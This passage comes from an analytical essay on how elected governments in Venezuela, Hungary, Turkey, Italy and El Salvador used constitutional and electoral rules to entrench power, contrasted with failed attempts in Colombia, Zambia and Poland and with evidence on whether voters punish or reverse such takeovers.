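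Brewer-Carías calls the assembly's conduct a coup d'état. The assembly's defenders rely on the doctrine of original constituent power, which separates the power to make a constitution from the powers a constitution creates, such as those of parliaments and courts. The French priest and politician Emmanuel-Joseph Sieyès gave the doctrine its classic form in 1789. He argued that the nation exists before any constitution, so no constitution can bind it, and institutions created by the old constitution cannot forbid the nation to write a new one. On this view, the power to amend a constitution is only a limited, "derived" form of constituent power, which the people lend to their institutions while keeping the original.

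There were good arguments for the doctrine in Venezuela. Requiring Congress to approve amendments gives a veto to politicians whom voters may want to remove. The 1961 constitution also had a weak claim to popular consent, since Congress and the state legislatures had adopted it. Its successor was the first in the country's history to be approved by referendum, according to ConstitutionNet. Brewer-Carías wanted Congress to amend the constitution first, but he says its majority leaders were unwilling to lead constitutional change.

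Critics often point to the low turnout. About 33 percent of registered voters voted yes in April, and about 30 percent did in December. This shows limited enthusiasm, but the people who stayed home did not vote for the old constitution either.

A better objection is that even if voters could set aside the amendment rules, electing 131 delegates did not necessarily give those delegates all the voters' powers. In April the voters had approved an assembly to write a constitution and submit it to them, but not the closure of Congress or the dismissal of judges. The court had also expressly ruled before the vote that the assembly would not have original power.

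The voters' approval of the constitution in December could arguably excuse what happened between August and November, but it cannot excuse the decree that followed the referendum. By then, according to the doctrine, the people had used their constituent power and chosen rules for appointing judges and election officials. The assembly ignored those rules within days, and the officials it installed then judged the government's later acts and ran its elections.

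In December 1990, Colombia also elected a constituent assembly that its constitution did not provide for, and that assembly also cut short the term of a sitting Congress. But Colombia used proportional representation and no party won a majority, so no party could write the 1991 constitution alone. The doctrine may therefore matter less than who sits in the assembly.

Brewer-Carías is a partisan witness, and some of his figures are careless. He gives Chávez 60 percent of the 1998 vote in his text and 56.2 percent in a note, and his turnout and abstention figures for April add up to more than 100 percent. ConstitutionNet repeats several of his numbers and refers to him by name, so it does not independently confirm his account. His case still holds up well because it rests mainly on dated decrees and judgments that anyone can check. He is less convincing on motives. He calls the electoral system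 a ruse but says little about the voters' approval of it.

By Kelsen's test, Venezuela had a revolution in 1999, although a court ruling had made it look like something less.

### Governing with a majority, 2000 to 2014

Chávez's opponents were the first to break the new constitution by force. In April 2002 a group of officers removed him and installed Pedro Carmona, the head of the main business federation, who dissolved the National Assembly and the Supreme Tribunal. Loyal troops and large crowds brought Chávez back within two days.

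The opposition then tried to remove Chávez through a recall referendum, a procedure created by the 1999 constitution. A recall succeeds if at least as many people vote to remove an official as voted to elect him, provided that turnout reaches a quarter of the electorate. In August 2004, after a government drive to register new voters, Chávez won with 59 percent of the vote. But on a literal reading of the rule he had lost his office, because nearly 4 million people voted to remove him and only about 3.8 million had elected him in 2000.

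The electoral authorities also required the votes for removal to outnumber the votes against. Brewer-Carías objects that this turned a recall into a plebiscite on whether the president should stay. The constitution's text supports him, but applying it literally would have removed a president whom 5.8 million people had just voted to keep.

The Supreme Tribunal had meanwhile become unreliable for the government. In August 2002 it decided by 11 votes to 8 not to try four officers accused of leading the coup. In May 2004 the government's narrow parliamentary majority passed a law that enlarged the Tribunal from 20 judges to 32, let a simple majority of deputies choose new judges, and made existing judges easier to remove. That December the majority filled 17 seats, enough to decide any close vote.

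Lower judges were even easier to dismiss. According to a 2003 report by the Organization of American States, which Brewer-Carías quotes, only 183 of the country's 1,772 judges held permanent posts. The other 90 percent were provisional or temporary, so the authorities could remove them without the procedures that protect permanent judges.

In December 2005 the main opposition parties withdrew from the parliamentary election a few days before the vote. They argued that fingerprint machines at polling stations could reveal how people had voted, and stayed out even after the electoral council agreed to drop the machines. Turnout was about 25 percent, and Chávez's supporters won all 167 seats without the government needing to break any rule. For the next five years the government could pass any law and fill any post without negotiating with the opposition.

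Chávez's government also used delegated legislation heavily. Under the 1999 constitution, three-fifths of the National Assembly can pass an enabling act that lets the president make laws by decree for a fixed period. Brewer-Carías points out that the constitution doesn't limit the subjects these decrees can cover. Chávez obtained such powers four times, including once in 1999 under the old constitution.

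In 2007 Chávez proposed a constitutional reform that would have declared Venezuela a socialist state and allowed him to run for re-election indefinitely. Voters rejected it that December by 51 percent to 49, and he accepted the result. The following summer, he used an enabling act that was about to expire to issue 26 decree-laws. Critics said these carried out parts of the reform that voters had rejected.

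The constitution barred the government from presenting a rejected reform again in the same presidential term, so the government brought back its re-election proposal as an "amendment", which was a separate procedure. It also extended the proposal to governors, mayors and deputies, which gave them their own reasons to campaign for it. In February 2009, 54 percent of voters approved it. This was defensible on a literal reading, because the text barred only a second "reform". But it allowed the government to repeat the vote until it won, and a single win was enough to end term limits.

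The next table compares the government's legislative strength with the two most useful supermajorities. A three-fifths majority could pass an enabling act, and a two-thirds majority could appoint the electoral council or call a constituent assembly.

| Election | Government seats | Needed for three-fifths | Needed for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 167 of 167 | 101 | 112 |
| 2010 | 98 of 165 | 99 | 110 |
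| 2015 | 55 of 167 | 101 | 112 |

In the 2010 election the government fell one seat short of the three-fifths majority needed to grant the president decree powers. That December, a few weeks before the new deputies took their seats, the outgoing parliament gave Chávez these powers for another 18 months. Chávez died in March 2013, and that autumn his successor, Nicolás Maduro, wanted an enabling act too. The National Assembly lifted an opposition deputy's immunity so that prosecutors could charge her with corruption, and her substitute supplied the 99th vote that the act needed. Each step had a legal basis, but the government was now changing who could vote in order to reach a majority that the electorate had not given it.

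### From the defeat of 2015 to open breach

In December 2015, during a severe economic crisis, the opposition alliance won 56 percent of the vote and 112 of 167 seats, just enough for a two-thirds majority. It owed that majority to an electoral law that the government had rewritten in 2009 to favour the largest party. In 2010 the same law had given Chávez's side 59 percent of the seats with about 48 percent of the vote.

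In its last weeks, the outgoing parliament appointed 13 new judges to the Supreme Tribunal, after a group of judges had retired early. On 30 December the Tribunal suspended the election of all four deputies from the state of Amazonas, three of them from the opposition, over an allegation of vote-buying. This left the opposition with 109 seats, just over two-thirds of the 163 remaining members but less than two-thirds of the full 167. Whether it kept its two-thirds majority therefore depended on whether the empty seats counted, as with the missing Communists in the Reichstag.

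When the National Assembly swore in three of the suspended deputies anyway, the Tribunal held the Assembly in contempt and declared all its acts void for as long as the three sat. They stepped down, then returned in July 2016, and the Tribunal went on annulling almost everything the Assembly did. In October the Tribunal approved the national budget in the Assembly's place. The same month, the electoral council halted a recall campaign against Maduro after criminal courts in several states had thrown out signatures.

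Suspending four deputies pending an inquiry might be defensible, but the Tribunal never held a new election in Amazonas. It used a dispute over three opposition seats to disable a parliament in which the opposition would still have had a large majority without them.

On 29 March 2017 the Tribunal ruled that it would exercise parliament's powers. Luisa Ortega Díaz, the prosecutor general and a longtime supporter of Chávez, publicly called this a rupture of the constitutional order. The judges withdrew part of the ruling within days, but large protests had begun, and more than a hundred people died over the following months.

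Maduro responded by calling another constituent assembly. The 1999 constitution had adopted the doctrine of original constituent power. One article gives the people the power to call an assembly, the next lets the president take the "initiative", and a third bars existing institutions from obstructing the assembly's decisions. Opponents argued that the president could only propose an assembly and that voters had to approve it first, as they had in 1999. The Tribunal ruled that no referendum was necessary. Maduro thus used the doctrine to bypass the voters as well as parliament, whereas Chávez had the voters' support when he used it to bypass Congress.

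The electoral rules also helped the government. Of the constituent assembly's 545 seats, 364 went to municipalities and most of the others to groups such as workers, students and pensioners. A rural municipality with a few thousand voters got one seat, while Maracaibo, the country's second city, got two. The opposition boycotted the vote on 30 July 2017. The government reported more than 8 million voters, but Smartmatic, the company that supplied the voting machines, said the figure was wrong by at least a million.

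In August the new assembly dismissed Ortega Díaz and took over parliament's power to legislate. A constituent assembly exists only to write a constitution, but this one sat until the end of 2020 and never presented one.

In the presidential election of July 2024, the government abandoned most of what remained of legal procedure. The Tribunal had upheld a ban on María Corina Machado, the winner of the opposition's primary, so a retired diplomat, Edmundo González, ran in her place. The electoral council declared that Maduro had won with about 52 percent, but it never published the results by polling station. Opposition volunteers collected printed tally sheets from more than 80 percent of the voting machines and put them online. The sheets showed about 67 percent for González and 30 percent for Maduro. The Tribunal certified Maduro's victory in August without releasing the figures, and he began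 a new term in January 2025.

The government had also broken the rules in 1999, but it could then point to three votes it had clearly won. By 2017 it no longer had a majority. A court whose members it had chosen still approved almost every step it took, so the orders given to officials and soldiers continued to look legal.

### After Maduro's capture

On 3 January 2026 United States forces captured Maduro and his wife, Cilia Flores, in Caracas and took them to New York to face criminal charges. His vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president, and most of the state that Chávez and Maduro had built stayed in place.

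On 29 October, Rodríguez promised elections under a "renewed" electoral authority but gave no date. Diario Jornada's *Delcy Rodríguez promete elecciones con una autoridad electoral "renovada"* (2026) reports that she described the timetable as a sequence of objectives. MercoPress' *I am the right person* (2026) quotes her as saying, "I know this state and I am the right person." Machado had returned to Venezuela a few days earlier and was pressing for a vote.

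The first objective is a new supreme court. On 22 October the National Assembly swore in a committee of 11 deputies and 12 civil-society representatives to assess candidates. CiudadCCS's *AN juramenta a los 23 integrantes del Comité de Postulaciones del TSJ* lists 127 applicants for the civil-society places. The procedure resembles the one that voters approved in 1999 and the constituent assembly bypassed within days. According to Montero's *Parlamento de Venezuela juramenta a miembros de la sociedad civil*, the campaign group Transparencia Venezuela objects that two of the 12 have ties to chavismo, the movement Chávez founded.

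In November, Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, set out the remaining steps, in order: a new court, a new electoral council, a formal declaration that the presidency is vacant, and an election within six months of that declaration (Otero 2026, *Rubio dice que en diciembre estarán las instituciones básicas para las elecciones*). The election would then fall in the third quarter of 2027.

None of this fits the constitution well. A vice-president may stand in for an absent president for 90 days, and parliament can extend that once by another 90. If the office falls permanently vacant in the first four years of a term, an election must follow within 30 days. Rodríguez had been acting president for about ten months when she made her promise, and nobody had declared the office vacant. Otero considers that declaration the main sticking point, because it would require her to give up the acting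 presidency after 27 years of unbroken chavista rule.

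## Which institutional weaknesses recur, and what stopped similar attempts?

Hitler, Orbán and Chávez worked under very different constitutions, but they exploited several of the same weaknesses. The table compares their takeovers with three others, in Italy, Turkey and El Salvador, and with three attempts that failed or only partly succeeded. A seat bonus counts as large if it reached ten points. "Late" means the movement gained or used the advantage only after it secured decisive control.

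| Case | Large seat bonus | One vote of one chamber can amend | Amendment rule changed or set aside | New supreme body | Emergency or decree powers | Courts refilled | Election rules rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1933 | no | no | yes | no | yes | late | late |
| Italy, 1922–26 | on paper | no | none existed | no | yes | no | yes |
| Venezuela, from 1999 | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
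| Hungary, from 2010 | yes | yes | yes | no | late | yes | yes |
| Turkey, 2002–17 | yes | no | no | no | yes | yes | late |
| El Salvador, 2021–25 | late | late | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Colombia, 2010 | no | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| Zambia, 2020 | no | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Poland, 2015–23 | yes | no | no | no | no | yes | partly |

No movement used all seven. Only Hungary's government could amend the constitution alone from the first day, and only Chávez used a new supreme body.

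### How one weakness opens another

A seat bonus is mostly harmless until it gives a party enough seats to use special powers, such as amending the constitution. In Turkey's 2002 election, parties with less than 10 percent of the vote received no seats, under a rule left over from the military government of the early 1980s. So many parties fell short that the AKP, led by Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, won 363 of the 550 seats with 34 percent of the vote. It was four seats short of the two-thirds majority needed to amend the constitution without a compulsory referendum.

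Where a single chamber can amend the constitution in one vote, a party with enough seats can rewrite the rules for courts, officials and elections, as Fidesz did in Hungary. Sweden's parliament can amend the constitution by simple majority, but it has to pass the same text twice with an election in between. A party planning such changes must therefore win again after voters have had a chance to read them.

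A movement too weak to amend the constitution may be able to bypass it, as Chávez did, through a constituent assembly that claims supreme authority. Such an assembly can close the legislature and dismiss the judges, which lets the movement exploit all the other weaknesses at once.

Emergency powers let a government act quickly and influence the vote on a larger change. Hitler's government used the Reichstag Fire Decree to imprison opposition deputies before the vote on the Enabling Act. Courts usually decide whether an emergency is real enough to justify such measures, which is one reason for a government to take control of the courts first. A friendly court can also reinterpret a rule that the government lacks the votes to amend.

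New election rules can renew the seat bonus at the next election, and with it the majority that made all the other changes possible.

### The self-amendment problem

Every rule for changing a constitution raises the question of how to change that rule. The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross thought this was a logical puzzle. If a constitution says that parliament may amend it only by procedure A, and parliament uses that procedure to replace it with an easier procedure B, then B's validity depends on a rule that allows amendment only by A. Ross concluded that lawyers silently assume a further rule, that everyone must obey procedure A until it is used to name a successor. The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart saw no contradiction, since A applies until the change and B applies after it.

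New Zealand's parliament needs the votes of three-quarters of its members, or a referendum, to change the voting age, its own maximum term and a few other election rules. But the section that imposes this requirement is not covered by it, so a bare majority could repeal that section and then change the other rules. Hungary's four-fifths rule had the same defect, which Fidesz exploited. No New Zealand government has done so, although the gap has existed since 1956.

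Making the amendment rule as hard to change as everything it protects is the obvious repair, but El Salvador had done this, and it delayed a change to the rule by only nine months.

### Italy, Turkey and El Salvador

When the king appointed Benito Mussolini prime minister in October 1922, the Fascists held about 35 of the 535 seats in Italy's Chamber of Deputies. That winter, parliament gave his government a year of decree powers over taxes and the civil service. In July 1923, as armed Fascists watched from the galleries, the Chamber voted 223 to 123 for an election law drafted by Giacomo Acerbo and known as the Acerbo Law. The leading list would get two-thirds of the seats, or 356, if it won at least a quarter of the vote, and the other lists would share the rest in proportion to their votes.

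In the election of April 1924, Mussolini led an alliance that included Catholics, liberals and conservatives and used intimidation, according to Wikipedia's *1924 Italian general election*. It won about 65 percent of the vote and 374 seats. A proportional system would have given it about 347, so the law's seat bonus added only about 27. The law may have helped Mussolini more before the vote, because it gave liberal politicians who wanted safe seats good reason to join the list that would probably come first. The socialist deputy Giacomo Matteotti compiled a report documenting widespread fraud and violence, according to EBSCO's *Mussolini Seizes Dictatorial Powers in Italy*. Fascists murdered him that June.

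Italy's constitution of 1848 had no special amendment procedure, so Mussolini could change it by ordinary law, without two-thirds of the seats. Laws passed in 1925 and 1926 freed him from responsibility to parliament and let his government legislate by decree. The seat bonus had guaranteed him a majority too large for restless allies to overturn.

In Turkey, Erdoğan already controlled much of the state before his largest constitutional change. A 2010 referendum had enlarged the Constitutional Court from 11 judges to 17. After part of the army attempted a coup in July 2016, the government declared a state of emergency. It was still in force on 16 April 2017, when Turks voted on whether to replace their parliamentary system with a presidential one. The police had arrested the leaders of the main Kurdish party in November 2016, and a decree had ended the election board's power to punish private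 broadcasters for one-sided coverage.

The amendments abolished the office of prime minister and gave the president all executive power, including the power to issue decrees. They also let the president choose four of the 13 members of the council that appoints and disciplines judges. Parliament chose seven, and the justice minister and the minister's deputy held the other two seats. Voters approved the amendments with 51.4 percent of the vote. On polling day the election board accepted ballots without an official stamp, although the law declared them invalid. Nobody established how many there were, so we can't know whether they exceeded the winning margin of about 1.4 million votes.

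El Salvador's president, Nayib Bukele, began with the courts. His party, Nuevas Ideas, won exactly two-thirds of the seats in the single-chamber legislature in February 2021. On 1 May, its first day, the new assembly removed every judge of the Constitutional Chamber and seated replacements without following the constitution's selection procedure. Olmedo (2025), in *From Term Limits to No Limits*, lists six articles of the constitution that protected the ban on consecutive terms. Under one, violating the rule of alternation in the presidency "compels insurrection", and another stripped citizenship rights from anyone who promoted re-election. In September 2021 the new judges held that the ban applied to the previous president and not to the current one. Bukele won re-election in February 2024 with about 85 percent of the vote.

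Even after that ruling, he was still barred from a third consecutive term. Under Article 248, one legislature had to approve an amendment by a simple majority and the next had to ratify it by two-thirds, so voters could object in the election between the two votes. Nuevas Ideas used this procedure to replace it. International IDEA's *Congress approves change to procedure for constitutional amendments* (2024) records that the outgoing assembly approved the change on 29 April 2024, after the election and three days before its successors took their seats. Voters had already chosen the legislature that would ratify the change, so they could not use the election to object. The new assembly ratified it in January 2025, allowing three-quarters of a single legislature, or 45 of its 60 members, to amend the constitution. Nuevas Ideas held 54 seats.

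The revised Article 248 still prohibited any change to the rules on alternation in the presidency. On 31 July 2025 the assembly changed them anyway, by 57 votes to three. Olmedo times the process at three hours and 47 minutes. The assembly approved the amendment and then, according to Human Rights Watch's *El Salvador's Democracy Is Dying* (2025), ratified it in a separate session two hours later. The amendment ended term limits, lengthened the presidential term from five years to six, and abolished the second round. International IDEA's *Legislative Assembly approves indefinite presidential re-election* (2025) reports that it also shortened Bukele's current term so that he could run in 2027. Without a second round, a president who became unpopular could still beat a divided opposition with well under half the vote.

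By Kelsen's test, El Salvador's July 2025 amendment was a revolution because it changed the constitution in a way the constitution forbade. Only the court whose judges the assembly had replaced in 2021 could have effectively ruled against it. LatinNews' *El Salvador* (2025) concludes that no number of constitutional "padlocks" can stop a determined autocrat. That seems too general, since the limits held until the government replaced the people who enforced them. Merino Menjivar's *When judges unbound Ulysses* groups the Salvadoran court's ruling with others in Bolivia, Costa Rica, Honduras and Nicaragua that also loosened limits on presidential terms. The Dominican Republic amended its constitution in October 2024 to bar future changes allowing unlimited re-election, but Verfassungsblog's *An Antidote To Constitutional Authoritarian Populism* (2024) doubts that drafting alone can prevent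 this kind of ruling.

Bukele is popular, largely because gang violence collapsed during his presidency. Olmedo cites a survey in which 67 percent of Salvadorans had some or a lot of confidence in him. But in the same period 58 percent thought they might well suffer for criticising him or the government. By August 2025 a state of emergency had suspended basic rights for more than three years. Amnesty International's *El Salvador* (2025) reports that the authorities had arbitrarily detained human rights defenders.

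### Colombia, Zambia and Poland

Álvaro Uribe, Colombia's president from 2002, was also very popular. Congress amended the constitution to let him run for a second term, and the Constitutional Court upheld the amendment in 2005. His supporters then collected signatures for a referendum on allowing a third term, and Congress passed a law calling the referendum. On 26 February 2010 the court struck down the law by seven votes to two.

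Some of the court's reasons were procedural. The signature campaign had spent far more than the law allowed, and Congress had altered the question that citizens had signed. But the judges also held that the power to amend a constitution does not include the power to replace it. A third term would have let one president influence the choice of too many of the officials meant to check him. The doctrine closely resembles the limit on amendments that Schmitt proposed in 1928 and most Weimar lawyers rejected.

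The Senate had elected all nine judges since Uribe took office, so ordinary turnover could have given him control of the court. It did not, partly because the president nominated candidates for only a third of the seats, while two other high courts nominated the rest. Uribe also accepted the ruling within hours. His former defence minister, Juan Manuel Santos, won the next election and soon broke with him.

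A court with the power to reject amendments can also use it in the president's favor, so the doctrine's safety depends on how judges are chosen. In February 2016, Bolivian voters refused to let Evo Morales run for a fourth term. The next year the constitutional court ruled that term limits violated his human rights, and he ran in 2019.

Zambia had more of these weaknesses than Colombia. A two-thirds vote in its single-chamber parliament could change most of the constitution. President Edgar Lungu had appointed the whole Constitutional Court, which ruled in 2018 that he could run again. He had also used emergency powers in 2017, after the speaker suspended 48 opposition members. His Bill 10 would have reduced parliament's control over public borrowing and the creation of ministries, among many other changes. It failed on 29 October 2020, when it received 105 votes and needed 111. Most opposition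 members refused to take part, which had the same effect as voting no because the bill needed the support of two-thirds of all members. Lungu lost the August 2021 presidential election by about 20 points and left office.

In October 2015, Poland's Law and Justice party (PiS) won 235 of the 460 seats in the lower house, the Sejm, with 38 percent of the vote. Its leader, Jarosław Kaczyński, had said in 2011 that there would one day be a Budapest in Warsaw. But amending the Polish constitution takes two-thirds of the Sejm, normally 307 votes, and a majority of the Senate.

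PiS took over the Constitutional Tribunal without amending the constitution. The outgoing parliament had elected five new judges, two of them for seats that would fall vacant only after its term ended. PiS had a fair complaint about those two seats and used it to claim all five. President Andrzej Duda refused to swear in any of the five judges, the new Sejm elected five others, and the government declined to publish some of the rulings that went against it. By the end of 2016, PiS appointees controlled the Tribunal. PiS then used ordinary laws to give the Sejm control over who sat on the council that selects judges.

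PiS had less success elsewhere. After large protests in July 2017, Duda vetoed two of three bills on the courts. The EU's Court of Justice forced the government to reinstate the Supreme Court judges it had retired early, and in 2019 the opposition won the Senate. Most importantly, the constitution requires proportional elections to the Sejm, so PiS could not copy Hungary's districts. In October 2023 PiS again came first, with 35 percent, but won only 194 seats against 248 for three opposition groups. Under Hungarian rules, a leading party facing a divided opposition might well have kept its majority. Although PiS's lack of a majority to amend the constitution had not protected the courts, it probably allowed the opposition to win the election.

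### Established parties as allies

In *How Democracies Die* (2018), Levitsky and Daniel Ziblatt give more weight to established parties than to rules. They argue that outsiders with authoritarian ambitions appear in every democracy, and that established politicians help them gain power, usually because they expect to benefit from an outsider's popularity and then control him. Giovanni Giolitti, then Italy's prime minister, put Fascists on his electoral list in 1921, which gave Mussolini's movement its first seats in parliament. Papen persuaded Hindenburg to appoint Hitler chancellor. Rafael Caldera, a former president of Venezuela, revived his career after the 1992 coup attempt with a speech sympathetic to the rebels' grievances. After returning to office, he freed Chávez from prison.

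In their counterexamples, politicians backed an ideological opponent to keep an extremist out of office. In a Brussels by-election in April 1937, the Belgian Catholic party joined the Socialists and Liberals behind one candidate against Léon Degrelle, whose fascist movement had taken many Catholic votes the year before. Degrelle lost with about 19 percent of the vote. In 2016, several leading Austrian conservatives supported a former Green leader for president against the far-right candidate, who lost.

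The theory fits Germany and Italy best. It does not explain Hungary, where Fidesz was itself an established party and did not need allies. In Venezuela, the old parties united behind a rival of Chávez at the last moment in 1998, but by then so few people trusted them that their support may have hurt the candidate they backed.

Allies matter most when a movement has fewer votes than the rules require. In 2017 Erdoğan's party had 317 seats and needed 330 votes just to hold the referendum. The small Nationalist Movement Party supplied the missing votes. The Centre Party gave Hitler the votes he lacked, while Lungu fell six votes short and PiS would have needed 72 more.

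### Voters who accept abuses by their own side

Elected leaders now end more democracies than soldiers do. Svolik (2019), in *Polarization versus Democracy*, counted the times the research group Freedom House downgraded a country's rating between 1973 and 2018. Executive takeovers accounted for 88 downgrades and military coups for 46, and since the 2000s executive takeovers have made up about four-fifths of democratic breakdowns. Most of these takeovers unfold over several elections, so voters have chances to stop them. Voters also say they value democracy. In the 2000s, between 70 and 90 percent of Venezuelans agreed with statements such as one calling democracy the best system despite its problems.

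Milan Svolik, a political scientist at Yale, suspected that such answers revealed little because giving them required no sacrifice, so he designed experiments in which people had to give something up for democracy. In *Democracy in America* (2020), Graham and Svolik asked a representative sample of 1,691 Americans in 2018 to make 16 choices each between two imaginary candidates for a state legislature. Each candidate had a randomly assigned party and personal traits such as age and profession, along with an economic and a social policy. In some pairs, one candidate had also endorsed an undemocratic measure, such as closing polling stations in areas that favoured the other party or ignoring court rulings by judges the other party had appointed. The descriptions avoided loaded words. Because these positions were assigned at random, any difference in vote share between candidates who held them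 and those who didn't measured how much voters punished undemocratic behaviour.

Across 21,604 choices between candidates, taking an undemocratic position cut a candidate's average share by 11.7 points, from 50.0 percent to 38.3. The loss was only 3.5 points in the pairings most like real American elections, where party and policy line up. About 13 percent of respondents would switch to the other party's candidate because their own party's candidate took such a position. Supporters of each party judged the other party's abuses more harshly than their own party's, and the difference was about the same for both groups.

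In their model, polarisation has this effect because a voter's dislike of a candidate grows with the square of their distance on policy, while the penalty for undemocratic behaviour is fixed. Suppose policy runs from 0 to 10, the penalty is 4, and the candidates stand at 4 and 6. Normally everyone above 5 votes for the candidate at 6. If that candidate behaves undemocratically, voters between 5 and 6 switch. If the candidates instead stand at 2 and 8, voters value democracy just as much, but only those between 5 and 5.33 switch. For voters above 5.33, the policy loss from switching outweighs the penalty.

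Graham and Svolik's data fit the model. In a simulated electorate made up only of voters who saw little difference between the candidates' policies, the punishment for undemocratic positions was 12.9 points. Among those who saw the greatest difference, it was 3.0 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Extensions of executive power, one of the main tools of a legal revolution, were among the undemocratic positions voters punished least. Voters also punished candidates more for adultery or underpaying tax than for undemocratic positions.

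These choices were made on a screen, but a Montana election in May 2017 allowed a partial check against real votes. The Republican candidate for Congress, who went on to win, assaulted a journalist the evening before the vote, when many people had already voted by post. Graham and Svolik compared the postal votes with those cast on election day and found that voters crossed party lines to punish him only in politically moderate precincts.

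Svolik also ran experiments in Turkey and in Venezuela, where in 2016 he offered voters a choice between a left-wing candidate who would keep the biased electoral commission and a right-wing one who would make it independent. A narrow majority chose the right-wing candidate, but most left-wing voters chose the left-wing one. *Identity, Partisanship, Polarization*, by Svolik, Lutz and Milacic, describes a later study that put similar choices to 10,001 people in seven European countries. *In Europe, Democracy Erodes from the Right* argues from the European evidence that disengaged citizens and voters on the right were the most willing to overlook abuses, although neither group wanted authoritarian rule for its own sake.

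How discouraging this is depends partly on the election, because a loss of 3.5 points would defeat a candidate in a close district but not in a safe one. Scoggins (2022), in *When Are Democracies at Risk of Democratic Decline*, pooled the experimental studies and found that respondents reliably punish undemocratic behaviour, but warns that the average hides an important subset of contests.

The experiments also make the choice clearer than it is in life, because they state each abuse plainly. Hungarians heard about their government's abuses mostly from media friendly to it. *Democracy Erodes from the Top* finds that European opinion on immigration, political trust and satisfaction with democracy hardly changed in two decades, and blames leaders more than voters for democracy's decline in Hungary and Poland. This is compatible with Svolik's findings, since leaders may start a takeover without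 public demand for it and then stay in power because their supporters like the alternative even less.

### How much do the rules decide?

Nearly every constitution has some weak rules, so a study of successful takeovers alone will find them in every case. Emergency powers appear in all six takeovers in the table, but they are also common elsewhere. Antal cites a survey of about 106 countries, by the legal scholars Tom Ginsburg and Mila Versteeg, in which 89 percent had detailed emergency provisions in their constitutions. At that rate, six countries picked at random would all have them about half the time. During the first months of the pandemic, 42 percent of democracies used such provisions, compared with 33 percent of autocracies. The six takeovers differed from these other cases in that the powers were used against the opposition.

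Other items on the list are common in stable democracies too. Greece gives its leading party up to 50 extra seats in a parliament of 300, but amending its constitution takes votes in two successive parliaments. In 2003, Costa Rica's constitutional court removed a ban on former presidents running again. Óscar Arias, a former president, won the next election, served one term and left office.

Combinations of rules explain more than single rules do. Hungary's seat bonus mattered because one chamber could amend the constitution in one vote. In Poland, PiS had similar aims and a similar bonus, but it governed for eight years without being able to change how the Sejm was elected. The comparison is imperfect because Fidesz won a majority of the vote in 2010 and PiS did not in 2015. If PiS had been more popular, it might have had the 307 Sejm votes needed to amend the constitution.

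Strict rules increase the number of people who must cooperate and could therefore refuse, but they do not guarantee that anyone will. People sometimes refuse even where only ordinary procedures apply. In 1937 President Franklin Roosevelt asked Congress to let him add up to six justices to the US Supreme Court, which had struck down much of his economic programme. He needed only an ordinary law, and his party held more than three-quarters of the Senate. But many Democrats opposed the plan from the start, and by the summer the court had begun to uphold his laws, which weakened the case for it. In July the Senate sent the bill back to committee by 70 votes to 20.

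## Can voters reverse a legal revolution?

Voters have removed several elected governments that had been dismantling the checks on their power, most recently in Hungary in April 2026. It is hard to say how often this happens. Executive takeovers make up about four-fifths of democratic breakdowns since the 2000s in Svolik's data, but those data cover only declines, and researchers who count recoveries define them differently.

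### Counting declines and recoveries

The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg records an episode of "autocratization" when a country's electoral democracy score, on a scale from 0 to 1, falls by a total of at least 0.1 over a period of years. By its count, nearly a quarter of the world's countries were in decline in 2025, and six of the ten newest cases were in Europe and North America. The count includes dictatorships that became harsher, so it covers much more than legal revolutions.

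The longer record is more encouraging. Re: Russia cites figures from Staffan Lindberg, who leads V-Dem's annual report. He counted 149 episodes of democratisation in 110 countries between 1970 and 2024, and 105 episodes of democratic decline in 75 countries. Of the 110 countries, 60 were democracies in 2024.

Marina Nord and colleagues' *When Autocratization Is Reversed* (2025) identifies 102 "U-turns" since 1900, in which a decline in democracy was closely followed by a recovery linked to it. About 52 percent of all declines became U-turns, as did 73 percent of those in the last 30 years. Nine in ten U-turns brought democracy back to its earlier level or higher. The data also include declines that began in dictatorships and recoveries that followed foreign intervention, so these figures do not measure how often voters reverse legal revolutions.

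Democracy can also recover and then decline again. Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr argue in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (2025) that most recent recoveries soon gave way to new declines. In a July 2026 Democracy Paradox interview, *Kim Lane Scheppele on Hungary's Narrow Path Back to Democracy*, Scheppele says that in about 50 years, no country that returned to democracy after a sustained period of autocratic rule stayed democratic for more than five years.

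Scheppele's rule seems too strong. In Slovakia, Prime Minister Vladimír Mečiar changed the election law in 1998 so that each party in a coalition had to win 5 percent of the vote by itself. Five opposition parties responded by merging into one, and Mečiar lost power that autumn. Slovakia joined the European Union in 2004 and was still a democracy two decades after the election. Scheppele could reply that Mečiar never controlled the state as thoroughly as Orbán did, but her rule would then rest on few cases.

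Levitsky and Way followed 35 regimes that were competitive authoritarian in the early 1990s, including Slovakia. Fifteen had become democracies by 2008. In some of the others the rulers lost power, but their successors governed in much the same way. A new government inherits its predecessor's unfair advantages and may want to keep them.

### Hungary's election of April 2026

On 12 April 2026 Fidesz lost to Tisza, a party led by Péter Magyar, who had been an obscure member of Fidesz's own circle until he broke with it in February 2024. Sadurski (2026), in *Special Feature*, compares the result with the previous election and finds almost the same numbers with the parties reversed:

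| | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Winner | Fidesz | Tisza |
| Winner's votes (percent) | 54 | 54 |
| Winner's seats (percent) | 68 | 71 |
| Runner-up | opposition alliance | Fidesz |
| Runner-up's votes (percent) | 37 | 38 |
| Runner-up's seats (percent) | 28 | 26 |
| Turnout (percent) | 70 | 79 |

Tisza won 141 of the 199 seats, eight more than it needed to amend the constitution. A proportional system would have given it about 107, a comfortable majority but 26 short of two-thirds. As in 2014, all the extra seats came from the districts. Tisza won 96 of the 106 district seats, about 39 more than its share of the vote would have earned. It won about five fewer list seats than its vote share would have earned.

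Fidesz had written these rules when it faced a divided opposition, and they rewarded whichever party came first, as Fidesz's defenders had argued in 2014. The district map might still have given Fidesz some extra seats in a close race, but a 16-point lead was far too large for that to matter.

Scheppele attributes the defeat partly to the economy. Inflation had reached 17 to 20 percent after the pandemic, and voters could see how rich the people around Orbán had become. Magyar told them that public services were failing because Fidesz had stolen the money. He also campaigned where Fidesz was strongest, visiting about 700 places in the countryside over two years. His supporters formed more than 2,500 local groups, called Tisza Islands, which ran book clubs or gave legal advice, and the party used them to find capable candidates. Scheppele's claim that rural votes counted two to three times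 as much as city votes looks exaggerated, since the largest districts had only about one and a half times as many voters as the smallest when Fidesz drew the map.

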